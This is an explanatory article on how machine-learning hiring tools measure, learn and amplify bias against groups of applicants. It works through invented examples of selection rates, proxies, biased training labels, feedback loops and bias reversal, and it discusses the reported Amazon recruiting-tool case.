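# Bias in machine-learning hiring tools: how models learn it from data, and whether expert judgement reduces it

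## What do machine-learning hiring tools do, and how is bias in them measured?

Machine-learning hiring tools are programs that score, rank or reject job applicants using patterns in earlier data, usually about people an employer has already hired or assessed. Employers are drawn to them partly because one online vacancy can attract thousands of applications, and partly because they hope for fairer decisions. According to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, much of the interest in these tools grew because human discrimination persisted and diversity initiatives had apparently failed to end it. But a model built on past decisions may repeat the prejudice in them. "Bias" can mean that equal applicants are treated unequally or that groups get unequal results, and much of the argument about these tools comes from confusing the two.

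Estimates of how common the tools are depend on what is counted. SHRM, the US association for human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (the methods note lists 1,722). It did not weight the sample. Of those surveyed, 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. SHRM counted any AI tool or technology, including software that extracts data from CVs, schedules interviews or places job advertisements, so the share of employers whose software scores people is presumably below 27%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a source for the statement that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The two figures almost certainly measure different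 things, because an algorithm can be a simple rule that few people would call AI, such as rejecting every applicant without a driving licence.

### One application from start to finish

Leila is an invented candidate for a claims-handling job at a large insurer. Software affects her chances before she applies. Advertising systems determine which users see the vacancy, job boards recommend openings, and a recruiter who searches for candidates gets a ranked list on which Leila may appear near the top or far down. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) groups these systems under "sourcing". They can exclude Leila without anyone rejecting her. If the advertisement never reaches her, she doesn't apply, and statistics about applicants won't include her.

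If she applies, the next stage is screening, which Brookings describes as often the most consequential because it is the main filter. A parser turns her CV into fields such as employers, dates and skills. Questions on the form filter out people who lack a formal requirement. A model then scores the remaining applicants against the job.

Some employers add an assessment. Leila may play online games that a model uses to infer her willingness to take risks or her processing speed, or she may record answers to set questions on camera. Models for recorded interviews can use her words, tone of voice and facial expressions.

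Employers use the score in different ways. Clients of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments that Bommasani and colleagues audited, could receive a "recommend" or "do not recommend", a red-yellow-green code, or five tiers. A person at the employer formally makes the decision, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many to review by hand, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. Employers can more easily reconsider low-ranked applicants when the pool is smaller. In earlier work that Bommasani and colleagues cite, for example, 18 to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist.

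If Leila passes the screening, people at the insurer interview her and make the final choice, perhaps with software that checks her background or estimates what salary she would accept. If they hire her, her performance ratings and length of service go into the company's records, which can be used to train the next version of the screening model.

### Training data, scores and cut-offs

To build a classifier, developers collect past cases as training data. Each case has inputs, such as the words of a CV or reaction times in a game, and a training label, which is the outcome the model should predict, such as "was interviewed", "was hired" or "sold a lot". Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model returns a score, often between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision.

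Pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The vendor's own analyses used a cut-off of 0.5. A score of 0.7 for Leila would mean, roughly, that she plays more like the insurer's current claims handlers than like a random player, not that she has a 70% chance of doing the job well. Unless the insurer chose those employees for their performance, the data contain no information about how well anyone does the job.

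Other vendors use other labels, and outsiders often cannot tell which. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) documented what 18 vendors of such assessments disclose about their data and prediction targets. Brookings reports that the vendors rarely gave details.

A ranking model sorts applicants, and the recruiter works down the list from the top. The cut-off is a position in that list, so Leila's result depends on who else applied. The same CV can come tenth one week and sixtieth another.

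With a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, the employer supplies no training data or labels. A recruiter pastes in the job advertisement and the CV and writes a prompt, such as a request to rate the candidate from 1 to 10. Any standard for a good claims handler behind the rating comes from the text on which the developer trained the model, from post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and from the wording of the prompt. Unlike the pymetrics classifiers, which always gave the same score for the same inputs, a language model can rate one CV differently on two runs, so auditors of language models have to repeat their questions many times.

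### Comparing groups

Suppose 400 people apply to the insurer, and suppose, unrealistically, that somebody knows which of them could do the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 120 | 80 |
| Recommended by the tool | 100 | 70 |
| Qualified and recommended | 90 | 60 |

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In this example, the rate is 50% for men and 35% for women. Demographic parity holds when the rates are equal, and here they differ by 15 percentage points. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most selected group, which gives 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 for women. Fabris and colleagues point out that the difference hides large disparities when few people are selected. If a tool selects 1% of men and 0.1% of women, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but men are ten times as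 likely to be selected.

US practice has a customary threshold for the ratio. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, in the text that the EEOC (2024) publishes (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment-discrimination law), agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The insurer's tool falls short of that. But a low ratio can be luck, so analysts add a significance test. With s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of both groups together, the usual statistic is

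z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

If the tool favoured neither group, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty. For the insurer, p is 170/400, or 0.425, and z is about 3.0. The gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) shows why the ratio alone is not enough. Two firms each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The formula above gives z = 0.5 for the small firm and 1.6 for the larger one, so neither difference is statistically significant. At the same selection rates, the larger firm would need about 145 applicants of each sex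 to reach significance.

The ratio of women's to men's pass rates also depends on the cut-off. In a hypothetical case, men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes half the men then passes 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.84. A higher cut-off that passes only 10% of the men passes about 7% of the women, a ratio of 0.69. Raising the cut-off moves the tool from acceptable to suspect, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

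The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines and is not law. The guidelines allow that smaller gaps may count as adverse impact and larger ones may not. In court, Raghavan and Kim explain, a statistical disparity only begins the case. The employer can answer that the procedure is job-related and necessary, and the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal results without proof of intent) unconstitutional. That opinion leaves the statute and private lawsuits in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC separately planned to rescind its interpretive rules on selection procedures, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027,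 the National Law Review reported. Outside federal enforcement, researchers widely use the ratio, and so does New York City's official guidance for bias audits of hiring tools.

Unlike these figures, parity conditional on qualifications takes account of who was qualified. It compares the share of *qualified* applicants in each group whom the tool selects, which statisticians call the true positive rate. The insurer's tool recommends 90 of 120 qualified men and 60 of 80 qualified women. Both rates are 75%, so the tool is fair by this measure, although it is suspect under the four-fifths rule for the same 400 people.

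Which verdict to believe depends mostly on whether the "qualified" row is accurate. Suppose it came from the ratings of managers who underrated women, and 120 women could do the job rather than the 80 counted. The tool recommended 70 women in all, so it found at most 58% of the qualified ones. Fabris and colleagues point out that measures that rely on such a label inherit any bias in it. These measures are also hard to compute, because performance data arrive late and only for people who got the job.

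A model can select two groups at equal rates and still be less accurate for one of them. Brookings describes a model that predicts perfectly for one group and no better than chance for another. It could select the same share of each, but many of the people it chose from the second group would go on to fail in the job.

### Identical applicants and unequal groups

The measures so far compare groups of real applicants, who differ in many ways besides sex or race. In a paired audit, the tester removes those differences by submitting two applications that are identical except for one sign of group membership, usually the name, and comparing the scores or decisions. The tester doesn't need to know who is qualified, because both applications list the same qualifications. US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which covers decisions that take a protected trait into account, from disparate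 impact, which covers unjustified differences in results.

A tool can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the insurer's model ignores names but gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, and Leila spent two years at home with a child. If an auditor changes "Leila" to "Peter", the score stays the same because the CV still has the gap, so the tool passes the paired audit. But if more women than men among the 400 have such gaps, the tool can still produce the impact ratio of 0.70. The gap is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait.

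Suppose a tool subtracts 0.05 from the score of every CV with a woman's name. Of 200 women, 120 would score above the cut-off of 0.5 without the deduction, but only 100 do with it. Of 200 men, 100 score above the cut-off. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but 20 women are rejected because of their names. A paired audit would detect this. A test of parity conditional on qualifications would too, if every CV that would score above 0.5 without the deduction counts as qualified, because all 100 qualified men pass but only 83% of the qualified women do.

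*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) observes that computer scientists who work on fair hiring have mostly aimed to satisfy group measures and seldom individual ones. A group measure that compares only selection rates would miss the second tool.

### How human employers do

Paired audits predate machine-learning hiring tools. In one form, the correspondence study, economists send invented applications to real employers and count callbacks. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs, each with a randomly assigned name. CVs with typically white names drew callbacks about 9.7% of the time and those with typically Black names about 6.5%, an impact ratio of 0.67.

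In a far larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent some 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Callback rates were between 23 and 25%, and having a Black name lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by about 2 percentage points. The ratio of the callback rate for Black names to that for white names is roughly 0.92, well above four-fifths, even though names were assigned to applications at random. The average also hides a lot of variation. Bommasani and colleagues report that Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

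Race is the best-studied case, but the direction of bias can vary. Fabris and colleagues report that most field experiments on sex find discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones.

A fair comparison with the 0.92 requires a paired audit of the tool rather than its impact ratio for real applicants. In a correspondence study the groups have equivalent CVs, so the ratio isolates the effect of the name. A ratio from real applicants also reflects any differences between the groups in schooling, experience and choice of vacancy. Some of the 108 companies probably screened the study's applications with algorithms of their own, so the 0.92 is not a purely human benchmark.

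## How does a model learn bias from past hiring decisions?

When an employer trains a screening model on its own records, the model learns from earlier recruiters' callbacks and rejections. If those recruiters favoured white names, as many employers in the correspondence studies did, the records reflect that preference. A model can also pick up bias from records to which no prejudiced person contributed.

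*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is probably the best-known account of how models learn bias from past hiring decisions. Barocas and Selbst argued that the discrimination is almost always an unintended result of using the algorithm, which makes its source hard to identify. They had already explained the analysis to the EEOC step by step in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), and Raghavan and colleagues later put similar questions to vendors of hiring assessments. Their work covers six ways bias can enter a model, spread across three steps of model building.

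| Step | How bias enters |
|---|---|
| Choosing the label | The label records recruiters' biased decisions |
| Choosing the label | The label records biased ratings, or unequal chances to succeed |
| Collecting cases | Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed (selective labels) |
| Collecting cases | The data hold too few examples of a group |
| Choosing inputs | The inputs measure ability less well for one group |
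| Choosing inputs | An input acts as a proxy for group membership |

### Learning from biased decisions

Suppose the insurer has records of 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups are equally able, and in each, 500 people passed a skills test and 500 failed. Recruiters took the test into account, but they advanced group B applicants only two thirds as often as group A applicants with the same result.

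| Advanced by recruiters | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 225 of 500 (45%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Failed the test | 75 of 500 (15%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

A developer deletes the column that records each applicant's group and trains a model to predict the label "was advanced" from the two remaining inputs, the test result and the district where the applicant went to school. The city is so segregated that everyone in group A went to school in the west and everyone in group B in the east.

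To find the scores that fit these labels best, take n applicants with identical inputs, k of whom the recruiters advanced. The model has to give all of them the same score s. If an advanced applicant counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, the total squared error is

E(s) = k(1 − s)² + (n − k)s²

The slope of this curve is −2k(1 − s) + 2(n − k)s, which is zero when s = k/n. The best score is therefore the share of such applicants whom recruiters advanced. Log loss, which developers use more often for classifiers, has its minimum at the same point. Western applicants who passed the test get 225/500, or 0.45, and eastern applicants who passed get 0.30. Western applicants who failed get 0.15, and eastern applicants who failed get 0.10. The average score is 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B. These averages exactly match the recruiters' rates, even though the model never received data on which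 group applicants belonged to.

If the developer deletes the district as well, everyone who passed the test scores 0.375, everyone who failed scores 0.125, and both groups average 0.25. The gap in scores therefore comes from the biased label and the proxy together. Depending on the cut-off, the gap in selection rates can be wider or narrower than the gap in scores, as the next section explains.

Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the records, letting the model predict them and counting the errors. This would not reveal the problem, because the held-back records come from the same recruiters, so a model that copies the recruiters' preferences does well. Barocas and Selbst make this point about validation in general, noting that the employer has no unbiased data to compare with and that a model will perform well on standard tests. *Study of the influence of a biased database*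 (2025) found that standard algorithms for choosing interview candidates predicted about 97% of cases correctly when the training data were free of bias, and got worse once the data were biased. An employer could see such a decline only if it knew who the right candidates were.

### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Vendors typically guard against disparate treatment by keeping race, gender and other protected attributes out of their models' inputs, according to Brookings. That precaution achieved nothing in the example because other inputs already contained the information the developer deleted. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this problem "redundant encodings". *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists postcode, university and use of language among the inputs that can stand in for race, gender or social background.

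Few proxies are as exact as the school district in the example. Suppose that only 90% of group A went to school in the west and only 90% of group B in the east, and that the recruiters had reacted to the group, not the district. They would then have advanced 29% of western and 21% of eastern applicants. A model trained on those decisions gives group A an average score of about 0.28 and group B about 0.22, so 64% of the original gap remains. In general, a single proxy that correctly indicates group membership for a share q of each group preserves (2q − 1)² of the gap, which is 36% when q is 80%.

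But a CV contains many such signals, and a model can combine them. Three proxies that are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, together preserve about 66% of the gap. A developer who reviews the inputs one by one might reasonably approve all three.

How much a model's inputs reveal about traits such as race or sex has to be measured case by case. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng found that additional electronic health information revealed little more about patients' race and ethnicity, which were still measured with substantial noise. This lessens the concern for health records, but the finding can't be assumed to hold for CVs, which may list a women's college or a Black students' association.

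The school district helped the model only because the recruiters were biased, but some proxies do predict how an employee will turn out. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software estimated how soon employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It also knew that distance could be closely correlated with race because of residential segregation, so it dropped the input, though other companies kept using it.

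The insurer loses no information about ability by deleting the school district, whereas Evolv gave up some accuracy. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" because they accurately predict differences that come from unequal circumstances. They see no obvious rule for how strongly an input must correlate with group membership to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it.

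### Performance as the label

Now suppose the developer replaces "was advanced" with "did the job well". For simplicity, assume the insurer hired all 500 people it advanced and measured their work accurately. In both groups, 80% of those who passed the skills test did the job well, as did 40% of those who failed.

Of the 225 western hires who passed, 180 do well, and of the 150 eastern hires who passed, 120 do, a share of 0.80 in both cases. Among those who failed, the share is 0.40 for both districts. The district is still in the data as a proxy, but it no longer helps to predict the label, so training gives it no weight and the model learns no bias from it. The average score is 0.60 for each group of 1,000 applicants.

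This result depends on measuring performance accurately. If managers supply the label and overlook a quarter of the good performers from group B, the gap returns.

| Training label | Average score, A | Average score, B | Passed the test, A | Passed the test, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was advanced | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Did the job well, measured accurately | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
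| Did the job well, as rated by biased managers | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Raghavan and colleagues point out that job evaluations can be biased against minorities, and that many companies don't keep comprehensive performance data, so a developer may have to work with whatever data exists. The vendors they studied generally let the client decide what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of service. According to Brookings, a model that accurately predicts biased reviews would pass a validation study, because it is valid for the biased outcome.

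Sales figures and length of service depend less on a manager's opinion, but they still depend on the conditions under which people work. Barocas and Selbst mention, in a footnote, workplaces that are hostile to a group but assess everyone by the same formal standard. Members of the group may really perform worse there because of how colleagues treat them, so the records may be correct. The insurer would get a similar result if its supervisors gave the most contested claims to people from the east and then counted closed files. The developer could not learn from any statistical test on those records that the eastern employees would have closed as many files as the others if given similar claims. Barocas and Selbst argue that an employer can improve the outcomes themselves by changing the conditions, for example with more training or a more welcoming culture.

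### Applicants whose performance nobody observed

The insurer has performance labels only for the 500 people it hired, not for the 1,500 applicants it rejected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The calculation above depends on the unstated assumption that the rejected applicants would have done as well as hired people with the same test result and district.

The assumption fails when recruiters act on information missing from the records, such as the impression an applicant made on the telephone. If they advanced people from the east only when the call went exceptionally well, the eastern hires would be better than other eastern applicants with the same test result, and the model would overrate the others. This can even reverse the bias, which the next section discusses. If most eastern hires instead came through an agency that sent weak candidates, the model would underrate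 other eastern applicants. The insurer can't tell which error it has made without hiring some of the people it would normally reject.

Brookings describes an extreme case, an employer that has never hired anyone from a historically Black college. Its records contain no evidence about such graduates. A model trained on those records will still score them, based on whatever other inputs they share with people the employer did hire.

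Some labels are missing even among employees. A vendor building a custom assessment needs current employees to take it, and Raghavan and colleagues ask whether those with the time and inclination to do so are representative of future applicants.

*Hiring as Exploration* tested a remedy on data from a Fortune 500 firm's recruiting for professional services. Ordinary supervised learning, the method described so far, favours applicants who resemble past successes. The alternative algorithm also gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was uncertain, so it chose some people from under-represented groups partly to learn how good they were. Compared with the firm's existing practice, it selected interview candidates who were more likely to be hired and more diverse. The supervised models also raised the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The comparison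 measures quality by whether the firm eventually hired the person, so it depends on the judgement of the firm's own interviewers and doesn't show how anyone later performed.

### Too few examples and less informative inputs

A group can be present in the records but too small to learn from. Suppose the insurer has performance data on 100 employees, 95 of them under fifty and five older, and that employees in both age groups have a 60% chance of doing well. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.6 × 0.4/n), where n is the number of employees in the group, or about 5 percentage points for the younger employees and 22 for the older ones. With only five older employees, the observed share could easily be 40% or 80%, and the model might learn a difference between the age groups that doesn't exist.

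This error can go in either direction, so having few women in the sample does not by itself mean that decisions will systematically disadvantage women. If recruiters had advanced the few women at the same rate as the men, the k/n rule would give both groups the same score on average. *Study of the influence of a biased database*, however, states that decisions based on such a sample will systematically disadvantage women.

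A group with few examples in the data is consistently disadvantaged when success looks different in that group than in the majority. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a few older employees who excel at a job without the credentials of their more numerous younger colleagues. A single model fitted to everyone will mostly learn the traits that distinguish the good younger employees. Overall accuracy can hide this failure. In an extreme example from Brookings, a model that is always right about 95% of people and always wrong about a minority of 5% is still 95% accurate.

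More cases would help there, but not when the inputs are less informative about one group. Barocas and Selbst give the example of the reputation of an applicant's university, which employers weigh heavily. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities less often, and the credential may reveal little about anyone's skills. In the following invented case, 600 of 1,000 applicants in each group could do the job.

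| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious degree | 500, of whom 400 capable | 125, of whom 100 capable |
| No prestigious degree | 500, of whom 200 capable | 875, of whom 500 capable |

In both groups, 80% of people with a prestigious degree are capable. Lacking one is much weaker evidence that someone isn't capable in group B, where 57% of people without the degree are capable, compared with 40% in group A. A model that uses only the degree gives a score of 0.80 to everyone who has one and 0.51 to everyone else. If the insurer interviews only those who score 0.80, it finds 400 of the 600 capable people in group A and 100 of the 600 in group B. This gap occurs even though the label is perfectly accurate and the groups are the same size, and ten times as many records would give the same result.

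Raghavan and colleagues call such unequal accuracy between groups differential validity. They consider it a top-level concern, but vendors have little incentive to address it because US law emphasises selection rates. Video assessments carry an obvious risk of it because several commercial facial-analysis products had different error rates by gender and race. Raghavan and colleagues also cite evidence suggesting that nobody can reliably infer emotions from faces, especially across cultures.

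The remedy is a better input, such as a sample of the applicant's work. Barocas and Selbst report that some companies had already used new sources of data to find skilled people without the usual credentials, and that this made their workforces more diverse. They worried about the cost of such data, since employers can read a degree on a CV for free.

### Resemblance to current employees

Eight of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied built assessments on data from the client's past and current employees. One vendor, Good & Co., invited employers to "[r]eplicate your top performers". A model built on such data can reproduce the make-up of the workforce even if managers rated every employee fairly.

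Suppose the insurer employs 400 men and 100 women as claims handlers, perhaps because few women applied twenty years ago. Men and women are equally good at the work, and the insurer fairly picks the best fifth of each as positive examples, which gives 80 men and 20 women. The vendor adds 100 random profiles as negative examples, half of them men and half women. If the inputs reveal sex and nothing else of use, the k/n rule gives men 80/130, or 0.62, and women 20/70, or 0.29. This gap arises without anyone underrating women. The model has correctly learned that a man is more likely than a woman to come from the list of top employees, because the insurer employs more men.

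The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the negative examples were also 80% male, both sexes would score 0.50. Bommasani and colleagues call pymetrics' negative examples random, but *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) states that the company sampled them to approximate the likely applicants. That study, which has four co-authors from pymetrics, also states that the positive examples were typically 50 to 100 high performers.

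Matching the applicants removes the part of the imbalance that comes from who applies. It leaves the part that comes from whom the employer hired and who stayed. If 60% of the insurer's applicants were men, for instance, the scores would be 0.57 for men and 0.33 for women. (Pymetrics also tests its models for adverse impact and adjusts them before use, one of the technical corrections that a later section examines.)

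### What Reuters reported about Amazon

The most frequently retold case of a biased hiring model rests on one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. According to them, a team in Edinburgh had been building programs since 2014 that gave candidates one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. It trained the models on CVs submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

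By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system was not gender-neutral in rating candidates for technical jobs. It penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but the sources said the programs could still discriminate in other ways. One of them said that the technology favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". If that is right, the models used proxies for sex that few reviewers would have thought to delete.

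Dastin doesn't specify the training label, so the cause of the penalty on the word "women's" is harder to establish than most retellings suggest. Training on CVs mostly from men is not enough to explain it. If Amazon had advanced women and men at equal rates, a model trained on "was advanced" would not generally have learned to mark down the word. The penalty could have come from past decisions that went against women, from a target that rewarded resemblance to a mostly male group, or from chance patterns among rare words.

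Later accounts explain the penalty differently. *Invisible Filters* (2025) attributes it to "male-dominated hiring data", although Reuters described CVs submitted to the company, not records of whom it hired. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a comment for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains it by how closely applicants' CVs resembled the training CVs, and supposes that few of Amazon's engineers had attended the women's colleges. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation. Brookings mentions the Amazon tool alongside a hypothetical algorithm that rewards playing lacrosse, but the Reuters article does not mention lacrosse.

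Accounts also differ on whether Amazon used the tool. The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies three years of use. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has published figures on how many women the tool affected, if any.

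Privacy International says Amazon gave up because of the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources also described a more basic failure: the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Executives had lost hope for the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

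## When does a model amplify the bias in its data, and when does it reduce it?

The insurer's model gave group A an average score of 0.30 and group B 0.20, because recruiters had advanced the two equally able groups at those rates. These scores copy the recruiters' bias without increasing or reducing it. The gap can grow or shrink when the insurer turns the scores into decisions, and again when it trains the next model on those decisions.

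### Cut-offs and ranked lists

In the simplest version of the model, the only input is the district where an applicant went to school. Everyone in group A scores 0.30 and everyone in group B scores 0.20. If the insurer sets the cut-off at 0.25, it advances all 1,000 people in group A and nobody in group B, whereas the recruiters advanced 200 people from group B. The gap between the two groups' advancement rates grows from 10 percentage points to 100.

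A model with more information can instead reduce the gap between the groups. With the skills test as a second input, people who passed it scored 0.45 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and everyone who failed scored 0.15 or less. At the same cut-off of 0.25, the people who advance are now exactly those who passed. They make up half of each group, so the gap disappears, although the scores are still biased. At a cut-off of 0.40, half of group A advances and again nobody from group B does.

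This happens because a cut-off treats all scores above it the same, and all scores below it the same. Choosing the cut-off that produces the fewest errors doesn't prevent this. Suppose the recruiters had advanced 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and the model had only the district as input. It would make the fewest errors by advancing everyone in group A and nobody in group B. According to *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always if its inputs separate the cases poorly, even when the two labels are almost equally common in the data.

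Real scores vary within each group, which makes the effect less extreme. Suppose the tool starts from the district's score and adds or subtracts points for how well the CV matches the vacancy. These points follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The insurer picks candidates in order from the top of the ranked list until it has filled its places.

| Places for 2,000 applicants | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio |
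|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 397 | 103 | 0.26 |
| 1,500 | 897 | 603 | 0.67 |

The recruiters advanced 500 people with an impact ratio of 0.67. The tool's ratio is at least that high only if the insurer advances three quarters of all applicants. The shorter the list, the smaller group B's share of it, and employers with thousands of applicants usually want short lists.

### What research on amplification has found

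The standard measure comes from research on images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, compared a group's share of some outcome in the training data with its share in the model's predictions. For the insurer, group A's share of the people advanced is

b = (advanced from A) / (advanced from A + advanced from B)

In the recruiters' decisions, b is 300/500, or 0.60. In the tool's list of 500, b is 397/500, or 0.79, so the amplification is 0.19.

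Zhao and colleagues' study, which made bias amplification well known, tested a model that identified the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 0.05, and it was 0.07 for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the people. But the bias grew for only 46% of the activities.

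Other researchers measure amplification by subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions. By this measure, the insurer's list of 500 adds 19 percentage points to the recruiters' gap of 10. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses the measure for the automated scoring of English-language learners and links amplification to having too few examples of the smaller group. Amplification also occurs with simple models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports on a basic logistic regression trained on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be classed as high-risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

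Research on when models amplify bias has focused on their size and training. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that image classifiers of medium capacity amplified bias the least. Very small models amplified it more because they had to rely on whatever features were easiest to extract. According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), longer training increases amplification when a model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, but reduces bias below the level in the data when it has fewer.

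These two results don't combine into a simple rule, and neither comes from hiring. They also don't cover the insurer's problem, where the scores fit the recruiters' decisions as well as the inputs allow but the ranked list still widens the gap. A developer has to check the selections at the list length the employer will use.

### Training on the tool's own selections

Suppose the insurer retrains the tool after each hiring round on that round's selections. Each round has 1,000 new applicants from each group and 500 places. The district's new score is the share of its applicants selected in the previous round, and the points for matching the vacancy vary as before.

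| Who selects | From group A | From group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 300 | 200 |
| Tool, first round | 397 | 103 |
| Tool, second round | 498 | 2 |
| Tool, third round | 500 | 0 |

After the first round, the tool learns scores of about 0.40 for group A and 0.10 for group B, so people from group B need a far better match than before to reach the top 500. By the third round, the records contain almost no successful applicants from group B. Keeping recruiters involved slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If recruiters decide half of the applications in every round at their old rates, the tool still selects only 2.2% of its applicants from group B in the second round and 0.3% in the third.

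The loop is harmful because the insurer fills every place from the top of the list. If it drew lots, giving each applicant a chance equal to the district's score, it would select about 30% of group A and 20% of group B indefinitely. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) similarly links the growth of bias to calibration, meaning how closely a model's outputs match the true frequencies. In its experiments, image models labelled new examples that then became training data, and the bias grew less when the first model was better calibrated. In some set-ups where the model labelled half of the new data, the bias fell, possibly because calibration improved as the dataset grew. Language models can form stereotypes from a few early outcomes without any retraining (see the next section).

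### How a higher bar can reverse the bias

In the loop, the model was trained to predict who was selected. When a model is trained to predict performance instead, discrimination by recruiters can have the opposite effect. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that if a group had to meet a higher standard to be hired, a model trained on the performance of the people hired may favour that group. They call this bias reversal.

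Suppose the insurer's recruiters telephone every applicant and can then accurately judge each person's chance of doing the job well. In both groups, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The recruiters hire applicants from group A whose chance is above 50%, but applicants from group B only if it is above 70%. The average chance is therefore 75% among people hired from group A and 85% among those hired from group B. Nobody recorded the telephone calls, so a model trained only on the district and later performance of the people hired gives every applicant from group A a 75% chance and every applicant from group B an 85% chance. It therefore ranks every applicant from group B above every applicant from group A.

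In general, the score for a group is

score = μ + E[U | U ≥ T]

Here μ is the average chance among all the group's applicants, U is what the recruiter learned beyond the records, and T is the bar minus μ. The second term is the average of U among the people who cleared the bar. It is 0.25 for group A and 0.35 for group B, because the recruiters raised T for group B. The more the recruiters discriminate against group B, the higher its score. If they had favoured group B with a bar of 30%, its score would be only 0.65, and the model would disadvantage the group they had tried to help.

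A different label removes the effect, even with the same recruiters and applicants.

| Training label | People in the training data | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the job well | Hired only | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Was hired | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Was hired and did the job well | All applicants | 0.38 | 0.26 |

A model trained on the label "was hired" copies the recruiters' decisions. The last label counts every rejected applicant as a failure, so it also lowers the score of the group that the recruiters rejected more often. A developer might choose this label to avoid blanks in the data. Rambachan and Roth prove that under either label, the more biased the recruiters are, the less favourable the model is to the group.

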